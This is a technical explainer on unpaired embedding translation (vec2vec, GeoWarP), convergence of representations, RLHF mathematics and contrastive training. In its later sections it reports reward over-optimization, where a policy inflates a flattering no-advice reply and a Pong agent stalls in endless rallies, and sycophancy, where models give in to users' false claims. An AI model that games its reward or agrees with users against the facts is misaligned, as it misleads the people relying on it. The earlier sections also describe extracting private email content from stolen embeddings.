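The sum is large when pairs that are similar in the first space are matched to pairs that are similar in the second. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, such as 512 and 768. Once the program finds a matching, Procrustes can turn it into a map. The difficulty is the size of the search. With 8,192 items on each side, T has 67 million entries, and the value of each depends on the others.

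Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this and other matching methods in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using text encoders built on different pretrained networks. They made the task easier by embedding the same 8,192 texts with both encoders, but the methods still matched almost no text correctly. The correct match's average rank was between about 2,660 and 3,890, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing. The methods had recovered some of the shared structure, but far too little to identify individual texts.

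### Learning a translation with vec2vec

The same paper introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between the embedding spaces of two text encoders using embeddings of entirely different texts. The motivating case is an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but doesn't have the documents or the encoder. The attacker can translate the vectors into the space of a known encoder and extract information from them there.

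To translate a vector from space 1 to space 2, an input adapter A₁ brings it into a shared space, a common network T processes it, and an output adapter B₂ takes it into space 2. The full translation is F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), and F₂ does the reverse. All the components are neural networks, so vec2vec can bend a space as well as rotate it. Training combines four kinds of loss:

- The adversarial loss uses discriminators to make translated vectors indistinguishable from genuine ones. Further discriminators do the same in the shared space.
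- The reconstruction loss, ‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖², penalizes changes to a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own.
- The cycle loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalizes changes to a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- The distance-preserving loss penalizes differences between the dot products of pairs of vectors with and without translation.

The 3-4-5 triangle shows why the distance-preserving loss is useful. Suppose a flexible network swaps two corners of the triangle. The set of three points stays the same, so a discriminator can't detect the mistake, and swapping the corners back gives a cycle loss of zero. Only the distances between particular corners change. When Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed the distance-preserving loss for one pair of encoders, the share of texts whose closest match was correct fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Removing the cycle loss or the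 discriminators in the shared space had the same effect.

Vec2vec was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, using a million embeddings from each encoder. On new texts of the same kind, it ranked the correct match first among 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. Some of these pairs were built on the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly even without translation. For encoders built on different networks, untranslated vectors match about 0% of the time, so vec2vec's 82% to 100% accuracy there comes from the translation.

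Performance on medical records was much less consistent:

| Encoders | vec2vec, Wikipedia answers and questions | vec2vec, medical records | No translation, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

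For GTE and E5, matching was worse with translated vectors than with untranslated ones. For GTR and E5, the average cosine similarity between a translated record and its true target was still 0.82, almost the same as on the original kind of text, but more than a thousand other records typically ranked ahead of the right one. The records probably lie close together in E5's space, so a translated vector can be close to its target but even closer to many other records.

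An embedding that is only approximately matched can still expose private information. For some encoder pairs, a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings recovered information about as many as 80% of 50 corporate emails. The test was lenient, since a reconstruction counted if GPT-4o judged that it leaked any information. One request to approve an expense report was reconstructed as a garbled sentence about an "upcoming expense statement".

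Training vec2vec is also unreliable, especially for unrelated encoders. Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained it on related encoders from 15 random starts, and 14 runs reached at least 80% correct matches within the allotted time. For unrelated encoders, only three did. A full run usually took between one and seven days, and for the main results they chose the best of several starts. Someone without paired examples has no direct way to check which run produced the right matches.

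### Matching landmarks first

Dar suspected that a rotation would be enough to match the two spaces, without vec2vec's neural networks or discriminators. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) first groups the embeddings in each space into a small number of clusters. Even if two collections have no texts in common, both may contain clusters about sport or medicine. The method then searches for the pairing of cluster centres under which the similarities within the two spaces agree best, as in Gromov-Wasserstein matching but with far fewer items.

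Once the landmarks in the two spaces are matched, the cosines between a text and the landmarks describe its position in a way that both spaces share. Dar repeats the clustering several times, because a single run may match the landmarks badly, and joins the resulting descriptions. Each vector from the first space is then paired with an artificial vector, the average of the vectors in the second space with the most similar descriptions. Procrustes fits a rotation to these pairs. Over 50 to 100 further rounds, the program applies the current map to the vectors, finds their new neighbours and refits the map.

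Dar reports that this matches or beats vec2vec while running on an ordinary processor with about 60,000 samples instead of two million. The result is also stronger evidence than vec2vec's success that the encoders produce similarly shaped spaces. A map that is close to a rotation works only if the shapes are already similar, whereas a neural network could match two differently shaped spaces by distorting one of them.

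Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to images and text in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*. Their method, GeoWarP, uses cluster matching to find a starting point for Wasserstein Procrustes:

1. It samples 10,000 vectors from each space, finds 30 cluster centres in each sample and matches them. It does this 30 times and combines the results.
2. It uses the combined matching to pair individual images with individual texts, and fits an initial map by Procrustes.
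3. For 100 rounds, it draws new batches of 10,000, finds the best one-to-one matching under the current map and fits the map again.

To score possible matchings of cluster centres, GeoWarP uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how well the pairwise similarities in two spaces agree. If A and B are the tables of dot products within each space, after centring, then

CKA = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

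This is the cosine between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector.

Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on seven vision models and three language models, using photographs and captions from the standard COCO dataset. They fitted the maps on separate sets of images and captions, then measured error as the average share of candidates that ranked ahead of the true match. This error is 0 for perfect matching and 0.5 for random matching. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to random. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, had an error of 0.0006. With 1,000 captions, GeoWarP would rank about 154 wrong ones ahead of the right one, and CLIP would usually rank none ahead.

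Even this coarse map let the vision models sort small photographs into ten named categories with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. It also worked when the photographs and captions came from different datasets, although the average error rose to 0.236. This makes it unlikely that GeoWarP had merely recovered a hidden pairing between the two halves of one dataset.

Two text encoders are much easier to match. On the kind of text used to train vec2vec, Schnaus and colleagues measured average errors of 0.0000 for GeoWarP, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.41 for vec2vec. The last figure differs greatly from vec2vec's published results, probably largely because those came from the best of several starts.

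GeoWarP's error across images and text also varies widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 21 pairs of vision and text encoders, with five random seeds for each. The average error was 0.146, close to the original figure, but 68 of the 105 runs had an error above 0.05, which the paper counted as failure. A wrong map could also score highly on the quantity that the method maximizes, so the score alone didn't reveal the failures.

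Yin and colleagues addressed this by using several vision encoders and several text encoders. The vision encoders all embed the same images, so the correspondence between their vectors is known, and the same is true of the text encoders. They combined the vision encoders' vectors into one pooled space and the text encoders' vectors into another, then searched for a single map between the two pools. They used Procrustes with the known pairs to map between each encoder and its pool. The average error fell to 0.0099, and none of the 105 runs failed. The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than any single pair of encoders, which suggests that pooling reduces the peculiarities of individual encoders. Average accuracy across ten image-classification datasets rose from 10.9% to 19.6%, which is still low.

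CKA is a good predictor of whether unpaired matching will succeed. Schnaus and colleagues found that it explained 69% of the variation in error across pairs of models from medicine, biology, astronomy and other fields. But calculating CKA requires paired samples, which someone using an unpaired method doesn't have. As a partial substitute, Yin and colleagues check whether maps fitted with other encoders produce the same matches. This check detected failed maps on COCO.

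### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024 to explain why separately trained networks arrange items in similar ways. As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) summarize it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between images and text, which suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about a cat both carry information about the same animal, so better models of images and text should have more in common.

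Jha, Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, converge so closely that a program can learn to translate between them without any pairs. This version covers fewer networks than the original but claims more about them. The near-perfect matching of text encoders by rotation supports the conjecture, at least for familiar kinds of text. The results on medical records support it less, since a universal translation should also work on specialist documents. They don't refute it, because the problem may be what vec2vec learned from its training texts.

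Gröger and colleagues question the evidence for the original hypothesis. They show that two features of larger models can raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models tend to use vectors with more dimensions, which raises CKA scores by chance when samples are limited. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that score is the highest of 768 comparisons and may be high by chance.

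To correct for both effects, they shuffled the images and captions so that they no longer corresponded, and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max[ (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ]

Here, s_max is the highest possible score, and τ is the threshold that unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was instead measured as the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the correlation stayed at about 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis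 and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixes up two differences. Counting shared neighbours tests which items are close together, while CKA tests the sizes of similarities across the whole space. They therefore added a test of which items are related across the whole space, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. These links also matched more closely between more capable models. At both scales, the match weakened when distances had to agree too. On this account, models converge at every scale on which items belong together, much more than on how far apart they are.

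Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, they argue that the usual test of shared neighbours, which uses 1,024 image-text pairs, captures only coarse structure. In a collection that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. They found that the number of neighbours has to grow in proportion to the collection, to 10,000 for a million pairs, to keep agreement from collapsing. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local may therefore be quite broad categories in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stops rising with language-model strength among recent models.

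GeoWarP's results are consistent with this coarse agreement. Schnaus and colleagues found that broad clusters matched more consistently between images and text than local neighbourhoods did. The apparent conflict with Gröger and colleagues arises because they measured whether agreement rises as models become more capable, while unpaired matching depends on how much agreement already exists. Longer vectors can't explain GeoWarP's success, because its maps were scored on genuine image-caption pairs that weren't used to fit them.

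Shared geometry also doesn't show why the embeddings are similar. Ramidi and Scharp accept much of the evidence for shared geometry but reject the conclusion that networks have found a fundamental level of reality. The similarity might instead come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the training data originate.

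### A map between unchanged models

Embedding alignment produces a map and leaves both original models unchanged. For two encoders with 768-dimensional embeddings, a Procrustes map is a 768-by-768 matrix, stored separately from either encoder. Yin and colleagues fitted theirs from saved embeddings, so they didn't have to run the encoders during the search. In the vec2vec scenario, the attacker couldn't change the first encoder because they have no access to it.

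A map can still connect two models into a system with a new ability, such as generating images from captions. Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs alone, using embeddings from a vision encoder as input. They then embedded captions with a text encoder, used GeoWarP to map the vectors into the vision encoder's space, and passed them to the generator. The images generally showed the right kind of object and scene but often missed finer details. This required no change to the text encoder and no further training of the generator.

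## How RLHF changes what a model writes

Unlike embedding alignment, RLHF changes a language model's weights, so the model replies differently to the same prompt after training. The model writes replies, and people say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training.

Suppose that an instruction-tuned model answers the meeting prompt in only three ways. It gives the rude reply with probability 0.6, "It depends" with probability 0.3 and the useful reply with probability 0.1. A real model would be rude less often and would spread its probability over a vast number of replies, but three are enough to show the calculation.

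### Turning comparisons into scores

First, the model produces two replies and a rater picks the better one. For example, the rater might pick the useful reply over the rude one. The rater only has to compare the replies, not write a good one or give marks out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

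A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and outputs one number, the reward r(x, y). Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

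P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' points giving each one's chance of winning. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the reply that the rater preferred and r_l is the reward of the other. Early in training, the reward model might give the rude reply 0.8 and the useful reply 0.5. It then predicts a 43% chance that the rater picks the useful reply, and the loss is 0.85. The gradient raises the useful reply's reward and lowers the rude reply's with a strength of 0.57, the predicted probability that the rater picks the rude reply. If the useful reply later leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the strength is 0.12,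 so comparisons that the reward model already predicts well have little further effect.

The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change them. Suppose that after many comparisons the rewards are 0 for the rude reply, 1 for "It depends" and 2 for the useful reply.

### Reward minus a penalty

We could now train the policy to write whatever scores highest. However, the reward model has learned from a limited sample of replies, and its scores are less reliable for replies unlike those. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model:

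maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over replies y that the policy π writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the same replies. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on replies that the reference model rarely writes. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

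With β = 1, leaving the example model alone gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always writing the useful reply gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, so the total is −0.30, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy is somewhere in between, and a short calculation finds it. The objective for one prompt is the same as

−β Σ π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

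The product in the inner denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of this distribution, π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

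For β = 1, the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing by this total gives the fourth column below, and the last column shows the result of halving the price of change:

| Reply | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "It depends" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Useful reply | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

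The formula also shows why instruction tuning comes first. If the reference model wrote the useful reply once in a million times, a reward of 2 at β = 1 would raise that to only a few times in a million. A reply with zero probability would stay at zero.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without changing the policy. A program draws N replies from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With N = 10, it would return the useful reply 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about as often as the policy trained at β = 0.5. But it has to generate ten replies for each one it returns, whereas RLHF changes the weights so that the policy needs to generate only one.

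### Policy gradients and PPO

Nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text, so training approaches the optimum by trial and error. Each round of a policy-gradient method has four steps:

1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished reply, and the program subtracts β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] from the score.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy earns on that prompt on average. The remainder is the reply's advantage, A.
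4. The program changes the weights to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The average change follows the gradient E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]. In the example, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the baseline is 0.5. The useful reply has an advantage of 1.5 but appears in only a tenth of the samples, so its average upward push is 0.15. "It depends" gets the same push because it has an advantage of 0.5 and appears in three tenths of the samples. The rude reply gets a push of −0.30. As the policy improves, the baseline rises and average replies lose their advantage. At the optimum for β = 1, the reward minus the penalty is 0.77 for all three replies, so every advantage is zero and so is the average update.

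Since the log-probability of a reply is the sum over its tokens, the advantage applies to every token in the reply. "Thank" and "them" both become more likely after the meeting prompt, although nobody marked which words made the reply polite. Training needs many samples to distinguish those words from the rest.

Writing replies is slow, so developers want several weight updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the replies come from an outdated policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) deals with this by comparing each token's probability under the new and old policies. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO maximizes

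min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave "Thank" a probability of 0.20. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.24 and is flat beyond that, so this batch provides no reason to go further. If the advantage is negative, the objective goes flat below 0.16. The minimum ensures that the gradient doesn't disappear when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction. Clipping limits the movement in one round, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

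The baseline often comes from another network that predicts the reward. Ettinger and colleagues use a simpler method for Olmo 3. The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If all the replies in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero, and the program discards the group.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games before anyone applied it to large chat models. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained on its scores. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as with the tasks' true reward functions. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. One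 simulated robot learned to do backflips, which people could judge but had no formula for, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 on a wide range of instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's replies. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. It then trained a reward model on rankings of four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. PPO then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The final model, InstructGPT, also continued next-token training on ordinary text during PPO, because PPO alone had lowered scores on tests such as reading comprehension. A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore those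 scores.

One example shows the change from continuing a prompt to following it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These figures combine the effects of instruction tuning and the preference stage. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, which had not gone through the preference stage. Since 50% would mean no difference, the preference stage had a large effect of its own.

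The choice of instructions mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 separately on two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the model tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. The public tasks were mostly ones that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

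Ettinger and colleagues published scores after each stage for a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which allows the same separation in a recent model:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a language model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
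| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

After instruction tuning, the model could already follow familiar kinds of instructions, and the later stages barely changed that score. The preference stage greatly improved its chat score, and reinforcement learning helped most with mathematics. Preference pairs also improved mathematics, probably because the better reply in many pairs came from a much more capable model, so the pairs reflected more than people's taste.

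### Over-optimizing the reward model

Errors in the rewards carry over to the optimum. Suppose the example model has a fourth reply, "What a considerate question! Your colleagues are lucky to have you." It gives no advice, but the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5. Its initial probability is 0.001, taken from the rude reply. At β = 1, its probability rises to 0.06, which does limited harm. At β = 0.5, it rises to 0.73, and the useful reply falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Lowering β here raises the measured reward while making the answers worse. This is called over-optimization, and a single scoring error on a rare reply can cause it because the exponential magnifies the highest rewards most.

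Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and further training optimized the policy for that part alone. They concluded that people need to keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

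A high training reward is weak evidence of a better model, even when automatic checks determine the reward. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, higher IFEval scores came with lower chat scores. Mixing in other tasks, including chat replies scored by a language model, avoided this drop. Training on the mixture produced lower rewards than training on one kind of task, but the resulting model did as well or better on the tests.

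*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models make mistakes. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 at telling relevant replies from off-topic ones, but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A reward model like this would rarely score the Danube sentence above a good reply, but it would often make that mistake with a well-written reply that breaks one constraint.

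The average score is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, but less useful for RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that training can go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of base model, even if the reward model scores well. One possible reason is that RLHF pushes the policy toward high-reward replies, including some that the reward model overrates and that a fixed test set doesn't contain.

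### Rater error and disagreement

Some of these mistakes come from the comparisons. Pairs of InstructGPT's contractors agreed on which reply was better about 73% of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, about 84% would take the majority side each time, so even a perfect reward model would predict an individual's choice only 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by contractors whose judgements they had learned from, and 70% of choices by other contractors. The small difference suggests that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared, but all the contractors had similar instructions from the same company.

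The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result for carelessness as for real disagreement. If 73% of raters prefer one reply, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1, whether the other 27% clicked the wrong button or had good reasons to prefer the other reply. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this doesn't account for disagreement. OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so its data couldn't show which questions people disagreed on. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than "human values" in general.

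Public preference data can contain more obvious faults. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and found identical pairs, empty replies and toxic replies marked as the better choice. On a cleaned version, the best reward model they tested was right 74% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One model was right only 25% of the time on a helpfulness test. GPT-4's choices determined which comparisons stayed in the cleaned data, so these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies with PPO, although Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to score the policies.

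### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters in the HH-RLHF data were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

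Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the closed-form optimum to work out when training makes this worse. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with a user's false claim. After training, that probability changes by

p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over replies that agree, and m₀ is the average over replies that don't. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger. Suppose a user says that the Danube ends in the Baltic, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. If the reward model favours agreement by 1, training raises the figure to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. If the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the figures are 3% and 7%. The same biased reward does much less damage when the model is already confident of the facts.

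Researchers trace the difference in reward to raters who favour agreement, and propose reducing the reward for agreeing replies just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In every set-up they tried, such differences in reward were common enough to change behaviour. But the formula describes a perfectly trained policy, which PPO only approximates.

Sycophancy can also arise without a biased rater. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by telling it that it was wrong after it had answered factual questions correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% of the time after training on preference pairs. The later reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase.

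The pairs contain no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of which shows a model giving in to a false claim. In about half of the data, the preferred reply comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on the difference between their replies seems to pass on this tendency along with the large model's abilities. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies.

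Filtering out as many as 60,000 of the worst pairs had only a weak effect on sycophancy, so the tendency seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Ordinary next-token training on the preferred replies raised sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did, which supports the explanation that the contrast between preferred and rejected replies is responsible. But preference training doesn't always raise sycophancy. In Tülu 3, another open model, GPT-judged pairs from a mixed pool of models slightly reduced it, while pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

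### What has become of RLHF

Current practice has moved far from InstructGPT's three steps. In Olmo 3, for example, people no longer make most of the comparisons. In half of the chat model's 260,000 preference pairs, the larger Qwen model's reply counts as better by default, without anyone judging the replies. For nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picks the better and worse replies from those of 23 open models.

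Training on these pairs uses DPO, which has the large practical advantage of needing no new replies from the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines only generated replies while eight updated the weights, and those eight still spent 75% of their time waiting.

Preference pairs can also improve a model when imitation doesn't. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate replies from Qwen3-32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used those replies as the preferred half of each pair and the small model's replies as the rejected half, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. The model could still learn from the difference between good and bad replies, even though the preferred ones were no longer good enough to copy.

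In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Code has to pass tests, and a reply to a precise instruction has to satisfy every constraint. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. Over-optimization is harder to prove when a program checks the answer, but the 32-billion-parameter model's chat score fell by about ten points during this stage.

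Open-ended requests still need a judge. The Amazon recipe leaves them to its final stage, while Olmo 3 mixes them in with the checkable tasks. In Olmo 3's training, Qwen3-32B would score each reply to the meeting prompt between 0 and 1. People's preferences affect the scores only indirectly, through the developers' instructions to the judge and whatever Qwen3-32B learned about good replies in its own training.

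## Why contrastive training does not produce a model that follows instructions

Unlike RLHF, contrastive training uses a loss that does not measure the quality of the model's replies. It can turn a language model into an excellent encoder while destroying most of its ability to answer questions.

### What the loss leaves open

The language modelling head is a matrix W with one row for each token. It turns the internal state h at the last position into the probabilities of the next token:

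p = softmax(Wh)

The contrastive loss depends only on the cosines between embeddings. The head's weights, W, don't appear in it, so training never adjusts them, and developers usually discard the head when they build an encoder.

The loss also constrains h only loosely. Rotating every embedding by the same amount leaves all the cosines unchanged, but it can change which word the model is most likely to produce. Suppose the state after the meeting prompt is (0.8, 0.6) and serves as the embedding, and the head's rows are (4, 0) for "Thank" and (0, 4) for "Tell" (all invented numbers). The two tokens score 3.2 and 2.4, so "Thank", which begins the useful reply, has a probability of 0.69, and "Tell", which begins the rude one, has 0.31. After a quarter turn the state is (−0.6, 0.8), the scores are −2.4 and 3.2, and "Tell" has a probability above 0.99, although the encoder is exactly as good as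 before. Training is unlikely to produce a neat rotation, but one would not increase the contrastive loss.

An encoder can still choose a reply from a list by returning the one closest to the prompt. This works only if the list contains a suitable reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible replies of ten tokens, far too many to embed. A language model doesn't need a list because it builds a reply by choosing one token at a time.

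### One network trained three ways

GritLM, the network that both embeds and writes, provides a direct test. Muennighoff and colleagues trained three versions of it from the base model Mistral 7B, each for the same number of steps. One version used only contrastive pairs, and another used only instructions with good replies. The full GritLM used both kinds of data and minimized

L = λ₁ L_contrastive + λ₂ L_next-token

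where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each loss.

| Model | Embedding score | Generation score | Generation without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no further training | 40.5 | 41.1 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive training only | 66.8 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Instruction tuning only | 41.2 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 55.5 | 51.6 |

The embedding score is an average over 56 datasets. The generation score averages six tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (reasoning puzzles), TyDi QA (questions in several languages), a coding test and AlpacaEval (open-ended requests). The last column is recalculated from the published scores without AlpacaEval.

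The version of GritLM with only contrastive training matched the full model at embedding text. But it scored 23.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and it solved 1% of the mathematics problems and none of the puzzles or coding tasks. Instruction tuning alone was also one-sided, raising Mistral's embedding score by less than a point.

AlpacaEval needs separate treatment because Muennighoff and colleagues entered a score of 0, without running the test, for models that can't easily serve as chat models. These include Mistral without further training and the contrastive version. When AlpacaEval is excluded, Mistral is only two points behind its instruction-tuned version, while the contrastive version is 40 points behind Mistral. Contrastive training therefore removed abilities that the model already had from next-token pretraining, in addition to failing to teach it to follow instructions.

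### How much of the ability is really gone

The damage may be smaller than the test suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped the language modeling head before contrastive training, then put it back so that the model could generate text. That head was fitted to Mistral's original hidden states, which contrastive training had changed. The new states may still have contained useful knowledge that the old head could not turn into words.

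The contrastive version also learned to use information from later tokens when processing earlier ones. This helps when embedding a finished text but is impossible when generating one, because the later tokens don't exist yet. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because SGPT, an older embedder built on the language model GPT-J, kept the usual one-way attention and still scored only 24.4% on MMLU. On the reasoning puzzles it scored 0%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-J.

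Much more of the ability survived in a different set-up. *ULME* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, to both embed and generate text with one-way attention throughout. Leaving out the next-token loss lowered MMLU from 76.5 to 61.8 and GSM8K from 90.0 to 74.2. These are large drops, but the model still did far better than guessing. Another of ULME's losses still used the model's internal states for the answers, so the comparison isn't purely between contrastive and joint training.

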